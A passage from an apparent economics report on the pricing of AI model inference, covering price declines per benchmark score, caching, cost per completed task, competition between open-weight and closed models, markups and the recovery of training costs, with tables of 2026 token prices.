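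The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *c* gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The sample for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, has only 21 prices, and the estimate's margin of error is wide enough to include no fall in cost.

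There are good reasons for the lower figure. Gundlach and colleagues count the extra tokens that newer models often use to reason before they answer, while Epoch AI's series does not. If a new model costs half as much per token as an old one but uses four times as many tokens, the cost of running the test doubles. Gundlach and colleagues' prices begin in April 2024, by which time the cost of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond had already fallen from $37.50 to 50 cents in Epoch AI's data. They also used many more models for each benchmark.

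In both studies, prices fell fastest at high levels of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the top group and only 1.7-fold in the bottom one. A new capability is expensive at first, when only one or two companies sell it. Its price then falls quickly, which leaves less room for further cuts. In Epoch AI's GPT-4 series on GPQA Diamond, the price fell from $37.50 to 13 cents in 14 months, then by only one more cent in the following seven. An annual rate calculated from the early decline is therefore a poor forecast of later price changes.

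Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins by repeating the estimate for open-weight models, which any host can sell, and removing the effect of falling hardware prices. The adjusted price still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better models and software.

Demirer and colleagues tracked the input-token price of the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's 40-fold.

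A weakness of all three studies is that two models with the same score may not be equally useful. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for almost any given score differ by up to a factor of a hundred, and that customers keep using several of the expensive models. Those customers may not have looked for alternatives, or they may have found that the cheap model is worse at their work in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. In the second case, the price of what they need has fallen by less than a thousandfold.

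### Why the average price paid was flat in 2025

In the same OpenRouter data, the average price that customers paid barely moved through 2025, which seems to contradict the thousandfold fall. Input tokens stayed close to $1 per million, while output tokens varied between about $2 and $4 with no clear trend.

This is because customers kept moving to better models. A developer paying $3 per million input tokens for a leading model in January 2025 could have switched by December to an equally good model for a small fraction of that price. Most developers instead bought the new leading model, which cost about the same as the old one. Anthropic, for instance, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February. Over the year, the Intelligence Index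 score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Laptops have followed a similar pattern for decades. A typical one costs about what it did some years ago, although the price of a given amount of computing power has fallen sharply.

Sellers rarely cut the price of a closed model after releasing it. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in only 1.8% of weekly observations of closed models, or 0.9% when weighted by use. For open-weight models, the figures were 5.5% and 10.5%. A customer who stayed with the same closed model therefore got almost none of the fall in prices.

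Demirer and colleagues calculated the flat average by pricing every input token at the full rate, because OpenRouter had only recently begun to report prices for cached input. If customers used the cache more as the year went on, the price they actually paid per token was falling. The average also may not hold for other businesses, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers and start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use.

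### Price changes in 2026

In 2026 the sellers changed their prices more often, both raising and cutting them. The table gives input and output rates per million tokens, in that order. Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic entries up to September come from Woolf, and the later ones come from Willison. The Gemini rates come from Google Cloud's price list.

| Date | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
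| Late April | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | $2.50 / $15 (previous model) | $5 / $30 |
| May | Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.50 / $3 (Gemini 3 Flash) | $1.50 / $9 |
| June | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | new top model | $10 / $50 |
| 30 June | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 (Sonnet 4.6) | $2 / $10, made permanent on 10 August |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
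| 21 August | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | cached input $1 | cached input $0.25; other rates unchanged |
| 3 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | new top model | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10 / $0.50 |
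| 22 September | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | $4 / $20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | cached input $0.20 | cached input $0.10; other rates unchanged |
| Early November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1) | $8 / $40 |
| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 (GPT-6 Astra) | $8 / $40 |
| 1 December | Google Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |

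Prices mostly rose in the spring. OpenAI doubled its rates with GPT-5.5, Google tripled them for its mid-priced Flash line, and Anthropic added a model at twice the price of its Opus line. Cuts began in the summer. The largest, 80% on GPT-5.6 Luna, came three weeks after the model's general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. OpenAI left the price of Sol, its best model at the time, unchanged that day. By 22 September, the Luna line cost 90% less for input and 92% less for output than it had in June. Anthropic made a similar cut to its small model, from $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5 to $0.10 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5.

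Google's price increase took effect on 1 December as planned. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reported the new rates that day, and Guyot (2026), in *Google double les tarifs de deux modèles Gemini 4*, confirmed the doubling a week later. The earlier rates were an advertised launch offer, under which Google Cloud credited back half of what customers spent. The standard price did not change, but developers who had built on the launch price will see their bills double. The standard price is also higher than that of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Google has also scheduled prices for three Flash models to double on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50, when another launch offer ends.

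At the start of December 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both cost $8 and $40, and Google's cost half as much. The cheapest current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all start at $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth of the price of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best.

### Why the average price paid halved in 2026

The average price paid was steady in 2025 but fell by about half in 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two indices. Silicon Data, which publishes AI price benchmarks, weights each model's price by the volume of tokens sold. Its index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen 54%, to below $1, by 22 October. Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, calculates the average price its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. That average was down 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February. Woolf cites a third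 source, the cloud company Vercel, where customers' cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level.

*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gives a slightly different peak for Ramp's series, $1.15 in March, followed by 68 cents in early September. Ramp may have revised its data between the two reports, but both show a fall of similar size.

An average price can fall because sellers cut their rates, because customers switch to cheaper models, or because a growing share of the tokens comes from the cache. A simple formula separates the effect of price cuts from the other two. It treats each model's new input, cached input and output as separate products:

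change in average price = sum of (old share of tokens × change in price) + sum of (change in share of tokens × new price)

The first sum is the effect of price cuts. The second is the effect of customers buying a different mix, and it can be large even when no price changes.

Suppose a company uses a model that costs $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output, the same rates as Claude Opus 5.5. In one month it uses 10 million tokens of new input, 8 million of cached input and 2 million of output. The bill is $81.60 for 20 million tokens, or $4.08 per million. The table shows three separate changes from that starting point.

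| | Tokens used (millions) | Bill | Average price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 20 | $81.60 | $4.08 |
| Agents reread 22 million more tokens from the cache | 42 | $86.00 | $2.05 |
| Two-thirds of the work moves to a model at a quarter of the price | 20 | $40.80 | $2.04 |
| The seller halves every price | 20 | $40.80 | $2.04 |

In the second row, the company has started to use agents. It buys as much new input and output as before, plus 22 million cached tokens that cost only $4.40 in total. List prices have not changed and its bill has risen, but the average price has halved. In the third row, list prices are also unchanged, and the average halves because the company has moved most of its work to a cheaper model. Only in the last row does the same inference cost less. An index like Ramp's or Silicon Data's would fall by the same amount in all three cases.

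In the market, all three changes happened at once, but the dates give some idea of their relative size. Roytburg reports that from 1 August to early September, OpenAI's average price in Ramp's data fell 38%, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents. Their average prices on 1 August were therefore about 77 cents and $1.15. The overall average was 68 cents in September, so OpenAI must have sold slightly more than half of the tokens. If its share was the same on 1 August, the overall average then was about 95 cents, and roughly 20 cents of the 47-cent fall since March came before August. OpenAI made its first big cuts to models already on sale on 30 July, too late to explain much of that early fall. Most of it must have come from changes in what customers bought, including new models launched at lower prices. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5.6 Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5 at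 half the price.

After 1 August, the effects of price cuts and of customers switching models are harder to separate. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced prices, but the most advanced models' share of use also fell from 53% to 45% over about a month. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Roytburg that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, also points to customers moving to open-weight models. That move can lower Silicon Data's index but does little to explain the fall in Ramp's, which counts only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

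Willison's usage on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 illustrates the effect of the cache. His coding agents read 57.6 million tokens from the cache but used only about 64,000 tokens of ordinary new input. They also wrote 769,000 tokens to the cache and generated 301,000 tokens of output. The tracking software calculated the cost at about $83. Fable 5's rates per million tokens were $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input, which match that total if writing to the cache cost $12.50 per million.

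| | Share of tokens | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 98.1% | $57.60 | 69% |
| Written to the cache | 1.3% | $9.62 | 12% |
| Other input | 0.1% | $0.64 | 1% |
| Output | 0.5% | $15.05 | 18% |

The average price was $1.41 per million tokens, although the model's posted input price was $10. As more people use coding agents, tokens like these make up a larger share of the total, and the average price falls even if everyone uses the most expensive model on the market. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, gave Phillips the same explanation for part of the fall.

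In agentic coding, the cached rate matters more than the headline rates. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of token expenditure, and that Anthropic's 75% cut to the cached rate with Fable 5.1 made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. Cached input was within that range as a share of Willison's tokens, but it was a smaller share of his spending because output and cache writes cost much more per token. At Fable 5.1's rates, the same day's work would have cost about $40, a saving of 52% with no change in the headline rates. The two leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the same input and output prices, but Anthropic charges $0.20 for cached input and OpenAI charges $0.40. Willison's token usage that day would cost about $32 on Fable and $43 on Astra, assuming cache writes cost 25% more than input.

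### The cost of a completed task

Most buyers care less about tokens than about getting something done. The cost of that depends on the price of tokens, the number the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model that costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.00 per completed task. A model that costs 80 cents per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time costs 84 cents, so the model that is more expensive per attempt is cheaper per completed task. This assumes the buyer can spot a failure at no cost, which is rarely true.

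Artificial Analysis publishes what it spends to run its benchmarks on each model, and models rank quite differently by this cost than by price per token. In figures that Willison reproduced in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $5,324 at its highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8,708, 64% more, although its price per token was 60% lower. Opus also scored higher, 58 against 53, so some of the extra spending bought better answers. Gemini 4 Argon matched Astra's score and cost only $2,407. At the prices Google has charged since 1 December, the same run would cost about $4,800, still less than Astra.

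Models with identical posted prices can also differ widely in cost per task. GPT-6 Luna, Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 all start at $0.10 and $0.50. At their second-highest effort settings or equivalent, they cost about 10, 12 and 25 cents per task, respectively, on Artificial Analysis's tests. Luna scored about 24 points. Ember and Haiku each scored about 34, so Ember provided roughly the same performance as Haiku for about half the money.

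A lower token price doesn't guarantee cheaper work, because the new model may use more tokens. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, and at two of three effort settings its drawing cost 37% and 48% less. At the highest setting, the cost rose from 63 cents to 89 cents because the newer model used about 22,000 output tokens, compared with fewer than 13,000 for the older one. One drawing per setting is very little evidence about the models in general.

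Over a longer period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned for longer. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the effort setting. Testers often run models at maximum effort to get the best score, whereas a business may get acceptable work at a much lower setting for a fraction of the cost. The total cost of a benchmark is also spread over wrong answers as well as right ones, so it understates the cost of each correct answer, most of all for weak models. It also leaves out the time people spend checking the output, which for some work costs more than the tokens.

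## Competition, open-weight models and pricing power

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026. Lower production costs explain only part of that cut, and the rest was probably due mainly to competition. How far competitors can push a price down depends on how readily customers will switch sellers.

### Price competition between sellers of identical goods

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how competition between two sellers can push their price down to cost. Suppose two hosts sell the same open-weight model, and each spends 44 cents to produce a million tokens. Customers want 100 billion tokens a day and always buy from the cheaper host. If both charge 80 cents, they split the market and each earns $18,000 a day above cost. If one drops to 79 cents, it takes every customer and earns $35,000, so both have a reason to undercut. They stop at 44 cents because any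 further cut would lose money on every token. Neither host can then raise its price without losing all its customers to the other.

In this theory, two sellers with the same costs are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost. If one can produce the tokens for 30 cents and the other for 44 cents, the first can charge just under 44 cents and keep the whole market, so the price depends on the second-cheapest seller's costs.

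The result depends on strong assumptions. Customers have to know both prices and see no difference between the services. Each host needs enough machines to serve the other's customers, because a host that is full gains nothing by undercutting. And neither host can expect the other to match a price cut immediately. Where sellers post their prices publicly and can match a cut the same day, a cut wins few customers and lowers every seller's income, so they may keep prices high without agreeing to.

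### Hosts of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the closest thing to identical goods in this market. Every host can download the same parameters, and none has to recover training costs. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, including any that had since left, and some models had more than 20 hosts. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, counted only the providers listed at a given time and found a slower rise, from 41 in December 2024 to 74 in July 2026.

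Most open-weight models have few hosts. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 137 models with a single host, 32 with two and only 14 with ten or more. Even a lone host has to be careful about charging a high price, because others could download the model and compete. When several companies sell a closed model, they don't necessarily compete on price. Nagle and Yue found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on five services at exactly the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it for all of them.

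Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models in December 2025, adjusting for each model's score, age, context length and support for reasoning. Open-weight models cost about 87% less. Other versions of the estimate range from 85% to 91%, and the paper's summary rounds the figure to 90%.

This price gap may not all be profit. Closed developers don't publish the size of their models, so some of those models may cost more to run.

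### Why hosts charge different prices for the same model

Bertrand's theory predicts a single price for each open-weight model, but hosts' prices vary widely. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used test questions to compare competing hosts of six open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B cost about 2.5 cents per million tokens at the cheapest host and 22 cents at the most expensive.

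Speed explains part of the price difference between hosts. In all 21 of the larger comparisons, the more expensive hosts tended to respond faster, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and delay. Fast service needs smaller batches, which raise the cost of each token, so some of these hosts are selling a faster service that costs more to provide. Hosts also pay different amounts for their chips.

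A host's price was a poor guide to its quality. The median correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05, and between price and availability it was zero. On one set of maths problems, hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75%. That test was small, but in a larger one, one host's copy of the model did nearly as well as the others on general knowledge and far worse on multi-step problems. Hosts can compress a model to save money, and two that advertised the same level of compression sometimes differed sharply in accuracy.

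In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one. The most expensive host did so in three. A customer therefore can't judge a host by its price and has to test each one on the work in question. Choosing the cheapest host that passed on both accuracy and availability saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive. That makes testing worthwhile for large customers, but a small customer may not save enough to justify the effort.

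All this gives hosts less incentive to undercut each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains only about 1.1% more use, whereas in Bertrand's theory it would win the whole market.

### Whether some open-model prices are below cost

Some models are offered free, and so below cost. Zhang and colleagues found that free versions supplied 33% of the OpenRouter tokens they could match to known models in the first half of 2025. That share had fallen to 9% by the second half of 2026. The free versions include some closed models and usually have usage limits.

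A very low price is only weak evidence that a host is losing money. Llama 3.1 8B sells for 2.5 cents per million tokens, and by Erdil's formula a fully busy H100 can produce that many tokens from a model of that size for less than one cent. Real services cost more than the formula suggests, but perhaps not three times as much, so the price may still cover the cost. A host with idle machines can also gain from any price above the cost of electricity, although it couldn't afford to replace its machines if the price stayed close to that cost.

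DeepSeek launched V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At the end of August, according to Zhang and colleagues, the price nearly quadrupled. The price of the larger V4 Pro fell by three quarters in June and then rose 3.6-fold in August. Production costs are unlikely to have changed that much, so either the low prices were below full cost or the later ones are well above it. Zhang and colleagues describe the initial V4 Flash price as a launch promotion. In February 2025, however, R1's prices were more than six times the cost of renting the machines, according to DeepSeek's own figures.

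Government support makes the question harder to settle. Chinese developers can draw on state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing power, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes. A company with a voucher can charge more than its own cost but less than the computing would have cost without the subsidy.

Nagle and Yue could not rule out predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out rivals and raises its prices once they have gone. Open weights make that strategy hard to carry out, because if DeepSeek charges too much for V4 Flash, any other host can offer the same model for less.

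### Why closed models keep a premium

According to Nagle and Yue, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They cost about six times as much per token as open-weight models, and customers often chose them even when an open-weight model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than the open-weight Qwen 235B, although Qwen scored 75% on the GPQA science questions, against 67% for GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00.

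Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if customers had switched to an open-weight model whenever one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Across the whole market, that would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025, but this total is very rough because it is extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1% of the market. It is also a saving only if the two models are equally good for the customer's purpose. Otherwise, it measures what customers were willing to pay for qualities that benchmarks miss.

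One explanation for the premium is that closed models are usually ahead. In the first half of 2025, open-weight models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an extra standard deviation of capability, about what the best models gain in a year, multiplies a model's share of use by fifteen at the same price. A rough calculation using their various estimates of price sensitivity suggests that customers would pay between 1.4 and 2.8 times as much for a 13-week lead, well short of the sixfold price difference.

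The developer's name seems to affect the price even when the product is the same. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' own prices for 43 open-weight models with the cheapest outside host of the same weights. The developer charged more for 86% of them, and the median price was 3.7 times the host's. Alibaba charged about six times as much as the cheapest host, while DeepSeek charged only 11% more. These are list prices, so they don't show how many people paid them. Buying from the developer at least avoids the risk that an outside host runs the model badly.

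Models also suit different kinds of work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues saw use of the previous Sonnet fall almost one for one as use of the new model grew, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The leading models also differed by type of work. Prices can be low even in a concentrated category. Translation was the most concentrated, close to having a single supplier, but customers had many cheap models to choose from and paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens.

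Trust and legal risk are harder to measure. Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons to prefer an established seller. For example, buyers may want someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, and employees may find it safer to choose a famous brand. Some buyers also wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a bill in the US Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act, would, with some exceptions, bar federal agencies from using AI from countries it classes as adversaries. Nagle and Yue's data can't separate these motives.

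Finally, switching models takes work. On OpenRouter, a customer can change models by editing one line of text, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and someone has to check the results. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual switching happens within five and a half weeks. Their data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, about half of the business customers in Demirer and colleagues' data used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those did over 90% of their work with one model.

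### Market shares in tokens, dollars and customers

Estimates of the share of work that goes to open-weight models range from under 4% to 45%, mainly because they measure different things on different platforms. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) has one of the more recent token counts.

| Period | Platform and measure | Open-weight share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
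| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter, tokens | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter, revenue | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| August 2025 | OpenRouter, tokens | 45% | Demirer and colleagues |
| December 2025 | OpenRouter, tokens | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| August 2025–February 2026 | OpenRouter, tokens | 25% | Lisk |
| Late August 2026 | OpenRouter, tokens | at least 26% | calculated from Zhang and colleagues |
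| September 2026 | Ramp, businesses using any open-weight or Chinese model | 3.6% | Roytburg |

Open-weight models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens because they are cheaper. If they supply 21% of the tokens at a sixth of the price, they earn about 4% of the revenue. The 45% figure is harder to explain, because Nagle and Yue found no more than 30% on the same platform that summer, and Demirer and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that the share stayed below 30%.

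The figure for August 2026 is a minimum because it covers only two models. Zhang and colleagues report how much each of DeepSeek's price rises moved their index, which weights each model by its share of tokens. Dividing each effect by the size of the price change gives that model's share, which is about 23% of all tokens for V4 Flash and 4% for V4 Pro.

Ramp's figure counts American businesses regardless of how much they use the models, and it may miss companies that reach an open-weight model through a general cloud account. Even so, the figure Roytburg reports suggests that open-weight models are a niche among ordinary companies, even though they handle a large share of developers' traffic on OpenRouter.

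Which company is ahead can depend on whether market share is measured in tokens or dollars. Ramp's average prices for early September 2026 imply that OpenAI sold about 52% of the tokens, but that Anthropic, which charged nearly twice as much per token, received about 63% of the money.

### The markup rule

Economists summarise a seller's pricing power with a formula, the Lerner rule:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity facing the firm

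The elasticity here is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it alone raises its price by 1%. A small price rise earns more from the customers who stay but loses the margin on those who leave. Profit is highest at the price where this gain equals the loss.

With an elasticity of 2, the margin is half the price, so a seller whose marginal cost is 44 cents per million tokens would charge 88 cents. With an elasticity of 10, the margin is a tenth of the price, and the same seller would charge about 49 cents. If it charged 88 cents anyway and the elasticity stayed at 10, it would lose more than 99% of its sales. Bertrand's case is the extreme, in which elasticity is infinite and the margin is zero.

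The rule fails when the elasticity is below one, because the firm would then gain from every price rise as its revenue grew and its costs fell. Lisk's estimate for groups of similar models from one developer is 0.78, and one of Zhang and colleagues' estimates is about 0.7, so neither can be the full response to price that sellers face. Customers who need weeks to switch will seem unresponsive to price in weekly data. More expensive models may also have advantages the researchers can't observe, which would make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

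Zhang and colleagues also use the rule in reverse, to infer the elasticity from the margin. If developers' prices are 3.7 times marginal cost, as the comparison with the cheapest hosts suggests, the margin is 73% and the elasticity is about 1.4. This estimate assumes that the cheapest host sells at cost. It is also based on open-weight models, and margins on closed models may be quite different.

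A company that sells several models can charge more for each one than the rule implies for a company that sells only that model. When OpenAI raises the price of its best model, some of the customers who stop using it will switch to OpenAI's cheaper models, so the company keeps part of their spending.

### Charging different buyers different prices

A seller that charges everyone the same price misses out on profit from customers who would have paid more and from those who would have bought at a lower price that still covered the cost. Price discrimination means charging customers different amounts for reasons other than cost, and sellers do it by offering versions that appeal to different people.

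In the earlier market of ten buyers, who value a task at anything from $10 down to $1, the most profitable single price was $6, which earned the seller $25 above cost. Suppose the three buyers with the highest valuations need an immediate answer and the other seven can wait until tomorrow. The seller can charge $8 for a fast service and $4 for a slow one. Three customers buy the first and four buy the second, so the seller earns $33 above cost. Seven tasks get done instead of five, while the buyers' total surplus falls from $10 to $9. The scheme works only if the delay bothers the first three buyers enough to keep them from choosing the $4 service.

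OpenAI's batch discount and fast mode follow this pattern, but both also reflect differences in cost. Batch jobs can fill machines that would otherwise be idle. Very fast tokens can cost over ten times as much to produce as slow ones, so doubling the price for speed may not be price discrimination.

The price differences between small and large models are much greater. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds gaps of up to 200-fold within one company's range and estimates that they are about ten times larger than the differences in cost. The tenfold estimate is uncertain because outsiders don't know what closed models cost to run. But a company would have good reason to price this way, since customers with difficult and valuable tasks buy the best model, while those sorting millions of emails look for the cheapest that will do.

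Subscriptions also let providers charge individuals and businesses different prices. An individual who would never pay $1,000 a month at API rates might pay $100 for a plan like Willison's, and many subscribers use much less than he does. A business that builds a product on the API often has to pay by the token. The cheap subscription tokens are hard to resell because each plan has usage limits and belongs to a particular user.

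Competition limits price discrimination. If one host of an open-weight model charged more to the customers most willing to pay, another could offer them the same model at the ordinary price. Price discrimination works best for a seller whose product has no close substitute.

### Interchangeable models or a lasting lead

Many developers believe that the leading models are becoming interchangeable. Woolf argues that they are hard to tell apart in use and that trying another requires only changing a setting, which leaves sellers with little protection from competition. Ramp's Ara Kharazian thinks tokens are starting to sell like a commodity. Fradkin (2025) disagrees in *Demand for LLMs*. He found that many apps use several models at once and that some new models attract new use instead of taking it from rivals. Both findings suggest that models differ enough for sellers to keep some control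 over their prices.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also concludes that closed models have pricing power in important work. Its main evidence is that usage hardly varies with price across models. This is weak evidence because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which could hide a strong response to price.

Lisk offers a more direct test. When the price of one product rises by 1%, use of another product in the same group (open-weight or closed) rises by about 0.13%, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.01%. On these estimates, cheap open-weight models would compete mainly with each other. But the prices of individual models hardly changed in Lisk's data, so he had to combine the models into groups. The data also end in February 2026, before that year's large price cuts.

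Those cuts suggest that the two groups do compete, at least for simpler work. On an OpenAI chart of model quality and cost per task, which Woolf reproduces, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Luna's input price fell by 90% between June and September, while the price of the best closed models fell by only 20% from its peak.

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight releases usually force closed developers to cut prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a measurable cut after each major release. But in the eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Zhang and colleagues found only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models, and five of those cuts were DeepSeek's own. Prices changed less often than at other times. Closed developers may respond later, when they price their next models.

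The evidence from 2026 on pricing power at the top of the market is mixed. Customers bought OpenAI's and Anthropic's new best models even though these cost at least twice as much per input token as the previous leaders. Anthropic's average price in Ramp's data was nearly double OpenAI's all year and had held near 90 cents since June. Customers may consider Anthropic's models worth more, or they may only be buying a more expensive mix.

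On the other side, GPT-6.1 Sol appeared in late September, less than four weeks after Astra and at a fifth of its price, and Woolf judged the two comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since cut their best models to the same price. Bertrand would predict matching prices for identical goods, but two companies would also match prices if each preferred to follow the other and avoid a price war. Falling costs also account for some of the cuts. Anthropic attributed the lower price of Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computing.

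Zhang and colleagues' data help reconcile the two views. A leading model usually loses customers while its price stays the same. It loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within 12 weeks of the initial surge in use, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older models account for almost none of it. Companies therefore earn the premium only while they are at the front. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year, even if no rival cut prices.

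## How sellers pay for research and training

A developer can charge a premium only while its models are among the best, and to stay there it must keep paying to develop new ones. Token prices therefore have to cover research and training as well as hardware, unless someone other than the customer funds that work.

### Why marginal-cost pricing leaves the training bill unpaid

A seller whose marginal cost is constant makes this profit:

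profit = (price − marginal cost) × quantity − fixed cost

When the price equals marginal cost, the seller loses its whole fixed cost however much it sells.

Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, in *Information Rules* (1999), explained how this affects books, software and databases, which are expensive to create and cheap to copy. In one of their examples, the phone company Nynex charged about $10,000 in 1986 for a telephone directory of New York on CD. Competitors then hired typists to copy out phone books, and once several companies had a directory, the price fell to a few hundred dollars and eventually to less than $20. Each company had already paid its typists, so it gained from any sale priced above the cost of pressing a disk.

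The same can happen to AI models of similar quality. But every token takes machine time, so competition doesn't push their price as low as a disk's.

### The price that pays for a model

Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a model that serves 5 quadrillion tokens in a year and costs $0.50 per million tokens to run. The year's running costs are $2.5 billion and the total is $4.5 billion, so the company breaks even at $0.90 per million:

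break-even price = running cost per million tokens + development cost ÷ millions of tokens sold

Development adds 40 cents to the break-even price. If rivals overtake the model after six months and it sells only half as many tokens over the year, development adds 80 cents and the break-even price rises to $1.30. The seller also needs $1.30 in the first half of the year if customers stay but competition forces the price down to $0.50 for the second half, because those later sales contribute nothing toward the $2 billion development cost.

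| Case | Development cost | Tokens sold (quadrillions) | Running cost per million | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 billion | 5 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| Rivals overtake it after six months | $2 billion | 2.5 | $0.50 | $1.30 |
| One model in three fails, and the other two pay for it | $3 billion | 5 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| Running cost falls by 80% | $2 billion | 5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
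| Sales grow tenfold | $2 billion | 50 | $0.50 | $0.54 |
| Sales and development cost both grow tenfold | $20 billion | 50 | $0.50 | $0.90 |

An 80% cut in running costs lowers the break-even price by only 44%, and development costs then make up four-fifths of that price. So better chips and software alone can't bring the price of a leading model close to zero. The price approaches running cost only if use grows faster than research spending, as the last two rows show.

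### The marginal cost controversy

Economists have long disagreed about whether customers should pay fixed costs. In 1938 Harold Hotelling argued that taxes should pay for building a bridge, and that there should be no toll if one more crossing costs nothing, because a toll only keeps people from using the bridge. Ronald Coase disputed this in "The Marginal Cost Controversy" (1946).

The earlier market of ten buyers, in which each task costs $1 to run, illustrates each economist's point. A price of $4 covers a training bill of $20, but three buyers go without. Their tasks would have been worth $6 in total and cost $3 to run, so the market loses $3 of value. With a training bill of $35, the loss is much larger. Nobody trains the model because no single price earns more than $25 above running costs, even though buyers would gain a surplus of $45 at a price of $1. Hotelling's subsidy would solve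 both problems.

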